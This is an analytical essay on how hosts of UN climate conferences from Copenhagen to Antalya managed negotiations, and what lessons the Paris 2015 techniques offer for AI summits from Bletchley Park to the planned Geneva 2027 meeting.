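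The islands gave up less than the clause suggests. The clause covers only claims based on Article 8, and a British lawyer quoted in Climate Home's *Did the Paris deal rule out climate compensation?* points out that it is in a non-binding part of the deal. But the islands also received little money. A draft of 5 December still included financial support for loss and damage, in brackets, but the final article does not say how anyone will pay for it. Governments did not agree to set up a fund until COP27 in 2022, again without any link to liability.

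The value of the temperature goal is also uncertain. The UNFCCC's *Draft text* (2026), which the Antalya conference did not adopt, expressed "deep concern" that peak warming would exceed 1.5°C. But the aspiration has gained some legal weight. The High Ambition Coalition's *COP31 Must Respond to Overshoot* (2026) cites an International Court of Justice advisory opinion, which it reads as requiring states to act together to keep 1.5°C within reach.

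### What the coalition asked for and what it got

Brun quotes a list of demands that Dean Bialek, a Marshallese negotiator, emailed to coalition members on 9 December, and concludes that the result was "very close" to that list. Members also made other demands in public. De Brum wanted $100 billion a year for developing countries, according to the Inquirer's *What's behind movement for 'high ambition' in Paris?*, and King and Arias Cañete mention legal force and common reporting rules.

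| Demand | Adopted in Paris | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Firm recognition of a goal below 1.5°C | "Well below" 2°C, with efforts towards 1.5°C | Partly |
| A collective path with deep cuts by mid-century | Emissions to peak as soon as possible and balance removals after 2050, with no fixed years | Partly |
| New targets every five years, informed by a stocktake | Both included | Yes |
| Binding language on carrying out the agreement | Binding duties to pledge, try and report, but not to meet the target | Partly |
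| Common rules on transparency | A shared reporting system | Largely |
| $100 billion a year in support | $100 billion as a minimum, according to Arias Cañete | Largely |

Bialek sent his list three days before the end of the talks, when everyone could see which demands had a chance, so it is weaker evidence than it looks. Arias Cañete says participants at the Berlin meeting in May already wanted a long-term goal, five-year reviews, transparency rules and a fair deal on finance. His summary of that meeting does not mention 1.5°C, which was the Marshall Islands' priority and became the coalition's most famous demand. It may therefore have become a common position only later in the year.

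### How much did it change?

The coalition was much smaller than its headline figure. A Marshallese official told Sethi that it consisted of 15 ministers who "negotiate on behalf of 91 countries", but then admitted they were there in their individual capacities. The official's list included Tuvalu, but its envoy, Ian Fry, told King "we're not part of it", although he had been at the Sunday dinner. Canada and Australia joined late, and King calls them "slightly odd members" because both had recently been major blockers. Australia had also opposed a plan that many island governments cared about, which would have helped people displaced by climate change. The Philippines announced that it had joined on 12 December, the day the conference adopted the agreement, according to Inquirer's *PH officially joins new High-Ambition Coalition* (2015).

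China and India never joined. Neither did South Africa, although it shared many of the coalition's positions, according to Engineering News' *SA not part of large coalition for legally binding climate deal*. Xinhua's *China denies rejection by 'ambition coalition' at climate change conference* (2015) reported that China's foreign ministry denied reports that the group had rejected it. An Indian commentary, Millennium Post's *High ambition coalition! Are you joking?*, described the coalition as an alliance between rich countries that wanted to shift the burden and 79 poor ones with few obligations. That is unfair to the islands, whose survival was at stake, but the coalition did have a real weakness in that many members could demand more ambition while having to do little themselves.

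Zhou (2015), a Chinese news agency report titled *巴黎气候大会最后阶段 欧美联手推出“雄心联盟”*, quotes an observer who called the coalition an old tactic of developed countries, which take the moral high ground and label others as obstructive. Zhou explains that the tactic worked because conference presidents had begun to overrule objectors, so looking like the majority had become important. Even an inflated membership could therefore have had an effect. Arias Cañete describes the same pressure approvingly, saying that the debate was now about "the willing versus the unwilling" and that nobody wanted to be unwilling.

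Earsom reports in *It's not as simple as copy/paste* that researchers widely regard the coalition as a key reason for the agreement's ambition. This opinion is less independent than it seems, because one of the three works he cites for it is an article by Brun, who was Norway's chief negotiator. Hirsch, who is also sympathetic to the coalition, gives part of the credit to the Climate Vulnerable Forum, a separate group of 43 countries that had campaigned for 1.5°C since 2009.

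Specific parts of the outcome give better evidence of the coalition's influence. The phrase "highest possible ambition" stayed in the text. Its two clear supporters before Paris, Switzerland and Norway, both belonged to the Berlin group, although evidently not all the other members had agreed on it in advance. According to Bialek, several developing countries tried and failed on the last Friday night to remove parts of the agreement on ambition, especially the long-term goal. Bialek had an interest in telling this story, and France was lobbying the same governments, so the coalition cannot claim all the credit. It probably helped most with the 1.5°C goal and the five-year cycle, where it had support from both rich and poor countries and faced few but powerful opponents.

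### After Paris

In 2016 the EU and the Marshall Islands tried to use the coalition in two other negotiations. Earsom compares the two negotiations using documents and interviews with 20 officials involved in the talks and one official from each secretariat.

The first concerned hydrofluorocarbons, refrigerants that warm the planet thousands of times more than carbon dioxide. Members met three months before the final session in Kigali, Rwanda, and encouraged island and African states to speak up. Micronesia, which had made proposals on the gases since 2009, helped lead the effort. More than 100 countries wanted a freeze on the gases in 2021, while India had proposed 2031 for developing countries. The parties settled on 2024 for most developing countries. Five of Earsom's interviewees credited the coalition with helping build momentum.

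The second concerned aviation emissions. The EU called the coalition together only weeks before the final assembly in Montreal. By then, the aviation body's council had endorsed a draft that delayed compulsory offsetting from 2021 to 2027. Small island states had rarely attended the earlier meetings, and most negotiators came from transport ministries. An EU official recalled that people came because they "had no idea what the HAC was" and were surprised to learn that they belonged to it.

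Earsom concludes that such a coalition needs three things: members who are present and able to act together, a forum that takes the issue seriously, and enough time before a single draft appears. The High Ambition Coalition had all three in Kigali and none in Montreal, so we cannot tell from these two cases which matters most.

The coalition soon weakened within the climate talks. Yamin links its "demise" after Paris to the election of Donald Trump and the failure of the EU and others to deliver. Its name survived, and 22 ministers signed its statement for COP31 in Antalya in November 2026. Tuvalu's minister signed, but ministers from the United States, Brazil and Norway did not.

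In Antalya, members used the consensus rule to refuse a weak text. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, report that the EU and a few vulnerable countries went to the presidency in the coalition's name and threatened to reject any pact without a plan for moving away from fossil fuels. The EU reportedly claimed that 130 countries supported this demand, but blocs with more than 100 developing countries did not. The account relies on unnamed sources, and its publisher, the Third World Network, has long supported the Like-Minded Developing Countries, so it may exaggerate Europe's isolation. Other reports confirm the refusals. allAfrica (2026) names Panama among the countries that rejected the pact, and according to Ganivatu (2026), in *Marshall Islands refuses to join consensus at COP31*, the Marshall Islands, the coalition's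 founding chair, also refused to join the consensus.

The threat stopped the pact but did not produce a stronger one. Carbon Brief reports more progress outside the formal negotiations, where no government could block the others. Growing groups of countries supported plans to move away from fossil fuels, and around 80 signed on to a target for electricity to supply 35 per cent of final energy use by 2035.

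## How much of the success was due to procedure?

Procedure probably determined whether governments adopted a deal they could already accept, and had much less effect on its contents. A host can only win agreement if there is a text every government can accept. Most rival explanations for the Paris Agreement are about why governments could accept a stronger text in 2015 than in 2009.

### The rival explanations

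Walker and Biedenkopf credit the French with winning delegates' trust, but they call a trusted chair "one of several necessary ingredients" and list what else had changed since Copenhagen. Each rival explanation also implies something about other conferences, so it can be checked against those as well as Paris.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The United States and China agreed | Conferences succeed when the two powers back the text | Both backed the Copenhagen Accord |
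| Renewable energy became cheaper | Agreement gets easier as prices fall | Antalya failed to agree on its main text in 2026 |
| Scientists issued a more alarming report in 2014 | Agreement follows bad news from science | A major report also preceded Copenhagen |
| Governments feared a second failure | The conference after a failure succeeds under any host | Five conferences had ended in agreement by 2015, so the fear should have faded |
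| Paris asked less of each country | Governments accept undemanding texts | The Copenhagen Accord was undemanding too |

The agreement between the United States and China is the most important of these. In Copenhagen, the two largest emitters reached a deal on the last night. In November 2014, a year before Paris, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced their targets together in Beijing. The United States would cut its emissions by 26 to 28 per cent from 2005 levels by 2025, and China's carbon dioxide emissions would peak around 2030. Walker and Biedenkopf call this declaration a major turning point. In a second joint statement, in September 2015, China promised a national carbon market and 20 billion yuan to help poorer countries.

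The two governments also settled some of the treaty's wording in advance. Their 2014 declaration said that countries' responsibilities should reflect "different national circumstances", which softened the old division between rich and poor countries. Negotiators later put the phrase into the Paris Agreement.

But two presidents cannot adopt a treaty by themselves. Monheim, writing on LSE's business blog, points out that the United States and all the other major powers supported the final package in Copenhagen as well as in Cancún and Paris. In 2009 their support came so late that other governments could only accept the deal or fight it. In 2015 other governments had a year to plan around it, which probably encouraged many of them to publish pledges. That early support does not explain why Nicaragua held back its objection in the final plenary.

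Cheaper renewable energy made pledges less costly, but prices fell gradually, and Cancún succeeded only a year after Copenhagen, too soon for the fall to have changed many governments' plans. *Putting the COP into collapse* (Meadway, 2026) says that solar and wind power with backup have become the cheapest electricity there is, but it discusses a conference that had just failed to reach agreement. Cheap clean power lets most governments promise more, but it also increases the threat to oil exporters.

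The scientific report is the weakest explanation for the success in Paris. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate research, completed its fifth assessment in 2014 and described the threat as more severe than before. But its fourth assessment came out in 2007, and the Copenhagen summit still failed two years later.

Fear of a second failure is harder to dismiss as an explanation. Paul Watkinson, a former EU negotiator quoted in Carbon Brief's *Experts* (2026), says that the conferences in The Hague in 2000 and in Copenhagen both collapsed before finishing their main task, and that governments took the work forward a year later each time. The Hague talks resumed in Bonn in 2001 and succeeded with the Dutch minister Jan Pronk still presiding, so a second attempt can work without a new president. This fear must have helped Mexico in 2010. It probably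 helped France less, although Paris was the first conference since Copenhagen that had to produce a new global agreement.

The last explanation, that the Paris agreement required less of each country, overlaps with one of the three techniques. Högl (2018), in *Enabling Factors for Cooperation in the Climate Negotiations*, finds that the plan for binding emission cuts in Copenhagen drove rich and poor countries into disputes over fairness. These disputes mattered less once each government could set its own target. Governments reduced the demands by switching to national pledges, so this explanation supports that technique and gives the French hosts less credit. But low demands were not enough on their own, since six countries blocked the Copenhagen Accord, which was equally undemanding.

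Other conditions had improved as well. In 2009 leaders met after a financial crisis. By 2015 air pollution had become intolerable in Chinese cities, which made China more constructive. The United States and the EU had learned from Copenhagen and spent the months before Paris finding out what others would accept. During the conference, the Americans also used their influence to restrain countries that might have blocked a deal. This was the same kind of diplomacy as France's, but France was not responsible for it.

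### Did Paris only finish what Copenhagen had started?

Some people think Copenhagen was the real breakthrough. During the Paris climate conference, the political scientist Joshua Busby called Copenhagen "a tremendous success" in Good Authority (2015) because it had largely replaced the attempt to assign targets by treaty with national pledges. The US Senate was never going to approve a treaty like Kyoto, so in Copenhagen the Obama administration sought an agreement that would commit every country to something but leave its legal form vague, and this set the stage for Paris.

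Busby correctly predicted that reporting rules would be binding and emission targets would not. He based this on American law and the history of the talks, without mentioning Fabius or Tubiana. He did not know how the conference would end, so hindsight cannot have influenced his argument as it may have influenced later interviews. This is decent evidence that the agreement's basic design did not depend on who chaired the conference.

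His argument is less convincing as a defence of how Copenhagen ended. The Accord contained national pledges whether or not the conference adopted it, and adoption would have spared governments a year of uncertainty. Europeans went on to agree a second round of Kyoto targets, which weakens the possible reply that only a public collapse persuaded them to give up on binding targets.

The Copenhagen Accord was not a treaty and had no five-year cycle. Its main contribution was to show that the United States, China and India would all accept targets they had chosen themselves. The French and their predecessors still had to turn that into an agreement nearly 200 governments would adopt.

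### How good is the evidence for procedure?

Cancún is still the best evidence that the host matters. Power and interests had hardly changed in the year since Copenhagen, and that was too little time for energy prices, climate science or relations between the great powers to explain the different result. But Mexico, unlike Denmark, could build on the framework of the Copenhagen Accord and benefited from governments' fear of a second failure.

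Monheim finds the same pattern in other negotiations. World trade talks broke down in Seattle in 1999 and succeeded in Doha in 2001. Talks on biosafety, the handling of genetically modified organisms, failed in Cartagena in 1999 and succeeded in Montreal a year later. These cases strengthen the argument, but in every pair the failure came first. A failed conference frightens governments and shows them each other's limits, so the next one has an advantage whoever hosts it. Monheim also has a professional interest in the subject, because he runs a centre that has held workshops for the governments of Fiji, Morocco and Argentina before they presided over summits.

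The comparison between Copenhagen and Paris is weaker. It covers only two conferences, which differed in at least eight ways, counting the three techniques and the five rival explanations in the table. Any one of these, or several together, could have caused the different outcomes. Terrorists had also attacked Paris two weeks before the conference opened, and nobody can say whether sympathy for the hosts softened any government's position. Most of the interviews took place after the results were known.

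This makes it hard to prove that a trusted chair was necessary. The ideal test would be a conference that lacked only a trusted chair, but Copenhagen also lacked an early deal between the great powers and a settled system of pledges. Walker and Biedenkopf have better support for the narrower claim that trust decided whether delegates would let the host write a compromise, since two hosts asked for this permission and only one received it.

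Högl relied less on memory. He interviewed only seven delegates, but he also used the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's reports on both rounds of talks to code countries' behaviour towards one another as cooperative or conflictive. The reports were written at the time, so the delegates' later knowledge could not distort them. Every reciprocal relationship he found between developed and developing countries in 2009 was negative, meaning each side met opposition with opposition, but several were positive in 2015.

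The coding shows that governments cooperated more in 2015, but not why. Högl relies on his interviews to explain the causes, and the seven delegates he interviewed came from the EU, the least developed countries, the small island states and an African country. None represented the United States, China or India. He concludes that an agreement in Paris would have been impossible without changes in several conditions for cooperation, including trust, communication and reputation. But he counts weaker enforcement among these changes, so his conclusion supports national pledges as an explanation at least as much as it supports the French presidency.

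A forecast made before the event avoids hindsight. Sprinz and colleagues (2016), in *Predicting Paris*, predicted the outcome of the conference with a survey of experts and two computer models of bargaining, and later checked the predictions against the agreed text. The experts' pooled answers were more accurate than those of individual experts, and the two models did not differ significantly from each other. Such models include what each government wants, how much it cares and how much influence it has, but not the skill of the chair. Accurate predictions from them would suggest that interests settled most of the content, which fits Busby's experience. But the researchers mainly wanted to compare forecasting methods, and a correct forecast of the terms does not show whether a clumsier host would have got them adopted.

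### Belém and Antalya

The two most recent conferences resemble Copenhagen and Cancún in reverse order. COP30 in Belém, Brazil, ended with an overall political agreement in November 2025. A year later, COP31 in Antalya, Turkey, ended without one, although most governments wanted much the same things as before.

Brazil worked in poor conditions. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 10–21 November 2025* (2025) describes severe geopolitical tensions, late and inadequate pledges, and at least eight proposals to add items to a crowded agenda. The Bulletin's analysis, quoted in IISD's *Challenging COP 30 Talks Elude Consensus on Fossil Fuels, Deforestation*, reports finger-pointing and constant points of order. Governments nonetheless adopted indicators for adaptation, a mechanism to help workers through the energy transition and a three-year dialogue on trade, according to C2ES's *Key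 Negotiations and Related Outcomes from COP30* (2026). They managed this partly by leaving out a plan for moving away from fossil fuels, which they could not agree on.

Antalya had a divided presidency. Turkey and Australia had both wanted to host. Turkey staged the conference and led its programme of voluntary initiatives, while Australia led the negotiations. The Turkish hosts described this at a United Nations briefing as "a unique arrangement". Murat Kurum, a Turkish minister, was president of the conference, and the Australian energy minister, Chris Bowen, was "president of negotiations". *History*, by the campaign group Power Shift Africa, quotes observers who blamed this arrangement for procedural delays and competing drafts. At one point a frustrated negotiator suggested that Turkey take over the talks, according to Chatterjee and Kung.

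The presidency made several mistakes that the French had avoided:

- **Surprises in the text:** the first draft, on 16 November, called for phasing out fossil fuels. The second, three days later, did not mention them.
- **Silence:** delegates then saw no new texts until the early hours of Sunday 22 November. Chatterjee and Kung report that several groups of developing countries had no consultations with the presidency in that time.
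- **Unequal access:** Volcovici and McFarlane (2026), in *Saudi Arabia's influence loomed large over failed COP31 deal*, report that an island negotiator's promised meeting with the two presidents was cancelled yet again, while Saudi officials saw them regularly.
- **Poor chairing:** Kurum let the EU speak in the closing plenary, then interrupted Ghana's environment minister about a minute into her statement for 54 African countries. He did not seem to know how to handle the point of order that followed.

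The last of these comes from the COP Observatory's *Who gets to explain a failure?* (2026), by the researcher Jen Iris Allan, who was in the hall. When Simon Stiell, the UN climate chief, walked over to advise Kurum, a live microphone picked up the reply, "Simon, take your seat". The exchange is reminiscent of Rasmussen in Copenhagen.

So far this fits the procedural explanation, but the countries that rejected the Antalya Pact objected mainly to its content. The African Group had more reason than anyone to resent how the talks were chaired, and it was still prepared to accept the text. According to Pardikar (2026) in *Counterpoint*, so was India, speaking for the Like-Minded Developing Countries. The EU and the other objectors wanted the text to mention fossil fuels, and Saudi Arabia and other producers would not accept one that did.

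A better chair could not have found wording that satisfied both sides. Kurum also could not have overruled the objectors, as Mexico had overruled Bolivia, because there were too many of them. Carbon Brief's *Media reaction* (2026) counts at least 32 countries that rejected the text, most of them presumably EU members. The outcome is consistent with Walker and Biedenkopf's theory, in which red lines come before trust, and suggests that hosts have little power over disputes where red lines conflict.

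A better presidency might have avoided the collision, however. The Antalya Pact was a "cover decision", a broad political statement that a COP does not have to adopt. Pardikar dates the recent habit of adopting one to Glasgow in 2021 and says Antalya's was the first that governments rejected. Chatterjee and Kung's sources say that one negotiator told the presidency it could instead issue a declaration in its own name, which would not have needed consensus. Kurum and Bowen had staked their reputations on the pact, and Watkinson calls this a political bet that failed.

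The rest of the conference did better, with governments agreeing on 36 agenda items by the presidency's count (Hürriyet Daily News, *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*), though many of the results were modest. *COP flop triggers backlash in Australia; Pacific nations express despair* (Menon and Jackson, Reuters, 2026) called Antalya the first COP since Copenhagen without a final agreement. Joanna Depledge, one of the experts Carbon Brief consulted, rejects the comparison because Copenhagen failed at the task it had been given, while Antalya failed at something its hosts had added. She seems to be right, and that makes the choice of what to put before the conference look as important as how the hosts ran it.

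Comparing Belém with Antalya doesn't isolate the effect of procedure any better than comparing the earlier pair. Bowen blamed the parties' strong red lines for the outcome in Antalya. Germanwatch's *From Bonn to Antalya* had already warned that the preparatory talks in June, held during an energy crisis, left too weak a foundation. The Belém agreement may also have made agreement in Antalya harder. Michael Jacobs, an expert on climate diplomacy whom Meadway cites, says Belém papered over the dispute about fossil fuels and that many governments refused to do so again. If so, Brazil got a consensus partly by postponing the dispute and leaving it to Turkey and Australia.

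### Necessary, helpful or unproven?

Getting an agreement adopted and making it strong are different achievements, and the three techniques do not contribute equally to both.

| Technique | Getting the Paris Agreement adopted | Making it stronger |
|---|---|---|
| National pledges | Necessary | Unproven |
| Conduct of the host | A minimum of trust was necessary; the full French effort was helpful | Helpful |
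| High Ambition Coalition | Unproven | Helpful |

Of the techniques used, national pledges are the most likely to have been necessary. No plan with assigned, binding targets ever had the support of the United States, China and India together, and nothing between 2009 and 2015 suggests that one could have won it. Whether pledges make an agreement stronger depends on later rounds of pledges, which have added little so far.

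A minimum of trust in the host was necessary too, since the Danes failed to get a text adopted that nearly every government supported. France did far more than the minimum to build trust, while Mexico won agreement with less effort. The extra work probably helped France get more ambitious wording past reluctant governments. Nobody has separated the effects of the confessionals, the indabas and the roaming ambassadors, so each is unproven by itself.

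Whether the coalition helped get an agreement adopted is unproven, because its opponents mostly wanted a weaker agreement and would probably have accepted one. The coalition more plausibly strengthened the text, especially on the 1.5°C goal. It is less clear that it secured the five-year reviews, since Good Authority reported during the conference that France and China had already endorsed a five-year cycle.

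## How have hosts run the AI summits, and what could they take from Paris in 2015?

In 2015 the French hosts spent much of their effort trying to prevent any of the nearly 200 governments from objecting on the last night. Hosts of AI summits have never had to worry about that, because a government that dislikes a declaration just doesn't sign it. Some of the French techniques are useful only for guarding against objections. Others take only courtesy and hard work, so any AI summit host could use them.

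### Bletchley Park and Seoul

The British government focused the first summit narrowly on the dangers of the most advanced AI systems, which might make cyberattacks and biological weapons easier to create or become too capable for people to control. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh explains in RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* that this narrow focus complemented work on wider social questions at the UN, the G7 and elsewhere.

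Britain invited 27 countries and the European Union to the ministers' day, according to Velasco and colleagues. The United States and China both came, as did every country that has hosted a summit since or is due to host one: South Korea, France, India, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates.

All the guests endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, which Britain published on the first day, so negotiators must have settled most of the wording before the ministers arrived. At a COP, they often argue over the wording until the last night. On the second day, a smaller group of leaders agreed on a further statement about safety testing. It applied only to that group, so countries outside the group had little to object to. In Copenhagen, a closed group of leaders had caused an outcry because they were writing a text for every government at the conference.

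South Korea and the United Kingdom organised the Seoul summit six months later. It repeated the format with the same participants, except that the leaders met by video. Henry de Zoete, who had led the British work on Bletchley, was one of Britain's "sherpas", the officials who negotiate on behalf of a head of government and do much of the preparation for such meetings. The smaller group of leaders adopted the Seoul Declaration, though Velasco and colleagues consider the companies' safety commitments the main result.

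They call both summits successful. De Zoete is one of their lead authors, so he was partly judging his own work, but the results they list are easy to verify and include an international scientific report on AI safety. They also concede that the first hosts knew a lot about advanced AI and that later hosts might not.

### The Paris AI summit

France took the series in another direction, renaming the meeting the AI Action Summit and expecting more than 90 countries. *After Paris* (Perlo, 2025) describes an event that France and India chaired together, covering subjects from AI's use of energy and water to tools for less common languages. President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in AI in France. Ó hÉigeartaigh writes that sessions on companies' safety plans took place in hotels around the city and the organisers put the discussion of the new scientific report in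 a back room.

The week before the 2025 Paris AI summit, the newsletter Transformer leaked the draft declaration. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, called its failure to address catastrophic risks "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude". Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* reports that the final version was identical to the leaked one. At the 2009 Copenhagen climate summit, a leak caused the Danish hosts to lose control of the negotiations, because they needed every government's consent to continue. The French hosts could ignore the criticism because they did not need unanimous consent. They may also have left the text unchanged because governments had already bargained over it for weeks.

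On the first day, *The Times* reported that the United States had set conditions for the statement, which was not to mention existential risk, the United Nations or AI's effect on the environment. If the report is right, France only partly met these conditions. The statement barely touched on the risks discussed at Bletchley, but its title referred to "sustainable" AI for "the planet".

The United States refused to sign, which many observers attributed to the language on diversity and inclusion. The United Kingdom also refused. Its government said the text did not offer "enough practical clarity on global governance" or properly address the harder questions of national security. According to RUSI's commentary, several other countries from the Bletchley process did not sign either.

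Both accounts come from people who wanted the series to keep to the Bletchley agenda, and they give France little credit for inviting three times as many countries. But France did lose the support of Britain and the United States, which had led the work on AI safety, over a statement that required little of anyone. This was partly bad timing. Donald Trump had been back in office for three weeks, and his vice-president, JD Vance, told the summit that he had not come to talk about AI safety. Ó hÉigeartaigh admits that he had underestimated how quickly political priorities were changing. A more attentive host might have kept Britain, but probably could not have kept the Americans without rewriting the statement to suit them.

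### New Delhi

A year later India persuaded both the United States and China to endorse a declaration, without asking either for a concrete commitment. The summit had seven themes, which India called "chakras", each with a charter, platform or set of principles. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) is a revised draft that EU governments received eight days before the summit. It contains the word "voluntary" ten times but not the words "risk" or "safety". In six places the signatories "take note" of an initiative, the same formula that the Copenhagen conference used to record the Accord without approving it.

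Governments could still sign after the summit ended, and IANS put the total at 91 countries and organisations on 24 February 2026. India's public broadcaster described an earlier total of 88 as "a broad-based global consensus" in *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (News On AIR, 2026). In the climate talks, "consensus" means that nobody in the room objected, but here it described a declaration that about three quarters of the countries present had signed.

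| | Bletchley Park, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who set the agenda | United Kingdom: risks of advanced AI | South Korea and the United Kingdom: safety, innovation, inclusion | France, with India as co-chair: five workstreams | India: seven themes |
| Who was invited | 27 countries and the EU | The same participants | More than 90 countries expected | About 118 countries took part |
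| How the text came about | Ready by the first day | Sherpas prepared it; leaders adopted it by video | Final text identical to the leaked draft | EU governments saw a revised draft eight days before |
| Who endorsed it | All participants, including the United States and China | A smaller group of leaders | Not the United States or the United Kingdom | 91 countries and organisations by 24 February 2026, including the United States and China |

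The two declarations that both the United States and China signed came from very different agendas, one narrow and one broad, so the choice of subject probably mattered less than the demands and the wording. None of the texts demanded much. At the Paris AI summit, the Americans seem to have objected to particular phrases. A year later, India's draft included respect for "national sovereignty" and praise for "industry-led voluntary measures", and it left out the word "risk". These differences could explain why the same administration signed India's declaration but not the Paris one. But a host achieves little if governments sign a declaration because it changes nothing.

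### Preparations for Geneva

On 12 August 2026, the Swiss government set out its plans for the Geneva summit, to be held on 21 and 22 June 2027. The Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) lists two priorities: AI as a source of prosperity for all, and the trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI. The government hopes for "partnerships, initiatives and joint approaches" that will last beyond the meeting. The announcement does not mention a declaration, so the Swiss are still free to try something else.

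On the same day, the government appointed Fabiola Gianotti as its delegate for the summit. She is a physicist who ran CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, from 2016 to 2025. Her job is to shape the summit's direction, bring in prominent participants and encourage ideas for what it might produce. Like Laurent Fabius in 2015, she comes to the subject from outside. But she has led an organisation in which many governments share the costs and decisions, which is useful experience for a delegate who will have no authority over the governments taking part.

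She also has to hold the Swiss team together. The environment, transport, energy and communications department leads the preparations, working with the foreign ministry, the economics ministry and other agencies, and Gianotti coordinates the whole effort. In Copenhagen, governments exploited a quarrel between two Danish teams, and France later put its officials under one roof to prevent a repeat. Nothing suggests a quarrel in Bern, but Gianotti joined after others had been at work for months, and it is not obvious whom a foreign government should call.

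The estimated budget of about 6 million francs covers only the main event, so a large diplomatic campaign would presumably need other money. Netzwoche's *Bundesrat Albert Rösti und Digitalswitzerland machen die Schweiz fit für den KI-Gipfel* (2026), a report in a Swiss trade magazine, calls this budget rather small. Sponsors may contribute, but the government says they will have no influence over the agenda or the political results.

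Albert Rösti, the minister whose department is in charge, told a business audience in September that the summit's most important aim was to show that Switzerland is the best place to invest in AI projects. He described the government's contribution as "trust", since no country can answer the open questions about regulation alone. A host may reasonably want some return on its money, but critics of the Paris AI summit complained that Macron had made it a showcase for French companies. In 2015 France gained trust partly by keeping its distance from its natural allies. Switzerland would find it harder to seem impartial if foreign delegations saw the summit as a trade fair.

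Rösti has also called for international AI rules to be as lean as possible, according to *Schweiz setzt auf minimale internationale KI-Regulierung* (2026). Members of the Swiss parliament want more. *Bundesrat Rösti will schwache KI-Regulierung* (Schurter, 2026) reported in October that MPs from every parliamentary group had asked the government to put global AI risks at the centre of the summit. One of them, the Green MP Gerhard Andrey, says in *Parldigi direkt* (2026) that the government hesitated at first but now recommends that parliament accept their motion. He wants the Geneva summit to produce an international basis for handling extreme risks, and standards and laboratories for testing AI models independently of the companies that make them.

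The government opposes a second motion, by the Social Democrat Linda de Ventura and 14 other MPs. They want Switzerland to use the summit to start talks on a legally binding agreement to control severe AI risks, according to Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026). Perlo made a similar argument after the Paris AI summit. He points out that governments began work on a climate treaty before scientists fully agreed about the danger, and argues that a draft agreement on AI would save time if the risks became concrete. He admits the parallel is imperfect, because only a few countries control the most advanced AI. A treaty process would also face the consensus problem, and six months is very little time to prepare one. The Swiss government's caution about a treaty seems sensible, even if its ambitions elsewhere are modest.

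### French techniques that need only effort

An AI summit host could repeat France's long tour of the world's governments without any rule or treaty if it had the people and money, but a much shorter tour could be enough. France had to try to win over nearly every government because any of them could object, while Switzerland mainly needs to know the views of the governments whose signatures would matter and a few companies. Geneva also makes these talks easier because most governments already keep diplomats there for the UN. In July a UN meeting on AI brought several thousand people from more than 170 countries to the city, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026).

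At the Paris AI summit, Britain said the text was too weak on national security, and the Americans reportedly wanted no mention of existential risk. These objections may be compatible. Ó hÉigeartaigh thinks a tight focus on the security of the most advanced models would threaten Vance's programme less than broad regulation would. If so, both governments might have accepted a paragraph about preventing criminals from misusing AI. To find out, a host would have to ask them privately, months ahead, and be willing to change the text afterwards.

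Switzerland has started to consult, although mostly with different kinds of participants. At a workshop in Zurich in spring 2026, two Swiss ambassadors discussed the summit's goals with about 40 people from government, business, universities and campaign groups, according to Digital Watch's *ICT4Peace hosts workshop to support preparations for Geneva 2027 AI Summit* (2026). ICT4Peace's *Geneva 2027 AI Summit Roadmap GenAI Zurich Checkpoint Report* (2026) records the participants' frustration with summits that produce principles that are never carried out. Further events in the "Road to Geneva" series are open to governments, businesses, researchers and civil society. These events may well produce good ideas, but they won't reveal what the Chinese or American government would privately concede.

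A listening tour before an AI summit would probably teach the host less than the French learned in 2015. Delegations told the French presidency their real limits because it was writing a text that would apply to them. A government that can decline to sign has less reason to confide in the host.

The promise of "no surprises" would be even easier to keep. The Swiss could announce when each draft will appear and send it to every invited government at the same time. Publishing the drafts would go further and make leaks pointless. AI summit hosts have not worked this way so far. The New Delhi draft came with a notice restricting who could pass it on. However, governments find it harder to back down from a position in public, and the French published their drafts only after many private conversations.

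At AI summits, the worst surprises have been about what the meeting would cover. Safety researchers came to Paris in 2025 expecting France to respect the work begun at Bletchley, but found that France had shifted the focus to other topics. A Swiss promise would therefore have to cover the agenda as well as the text. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications says the framework should stay open enough to allow for new developments, which is wise given how much AI changes in six months. The government could still set a date after which it would add no new topics.

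The French technique that AI summits have adopted most fully is partnership with the previous host. Britain helped South Korea, India co-chaired the French summit before holding its own, and Switzerland prepared its bid in close contact with India. According to Digital Watch, the Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, said at the New Delhi summit that he looked forward to working with the Emirates, the hosts for 2028.

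In 2015 Peru helped France win the trust of developing countries, and India could do the same for Switzerland. Rösti has said that the participation of developing countries will be one of the summit's main concerns, and an Indian co-chair for that part of the programme would make this more credible. It might also offset Switzerland's association with the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of some 40 governments that promotes human rights on the internet and does not include China. Switzerland chairs the coalition in 2026, and Rösti spoke for it at the July meeting, where he warned against arbitrary surveillance. He had every right to, but France took care in 2015 not to be seen as the spokesman of a bloc.

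These partnerships have not given the series a consistent purpose. India co-chaired the Paris summit but then chose new themes for New Delhi, just as France had chosen new themes after Seoul. Transformer criticizes the Paris AI summit for ignoring the promises companies had made nine months earlier. Officials can pass on contacts and practical lessons to the next host, but the next government will still want its own theme.

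### Techniques that depend on the rules

Shared drafting worked in 2015 because governments expected to live with the result. The French published a draft, collected complaints and revised the text three times in four days. A two-day summit is too short for this, so Switzerland would have to do it by correspondence or in meetings of sherpas during the spring. Organizing this only takes effort, but it is harder to give governments a reason to compromise.

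Suppose five governments would accept declarations of a strength up to 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 on some scale. Under a consensus rule, the strongest declaration that can pass has a strength of 2, unless the host can offer the most reluctant government something in return. France did this in 2015, when it gave developing countries favourable wording on money in the hope of stronger climate goals. If signing is optional, the host can publish a declaration of strength 6 at once and collect three signatures, and no single government can stop it. But the host and the two governments that stay out then have no need to bargain with each other. If companies from those two countries build the most capable AI, the three signatures may mean very little.

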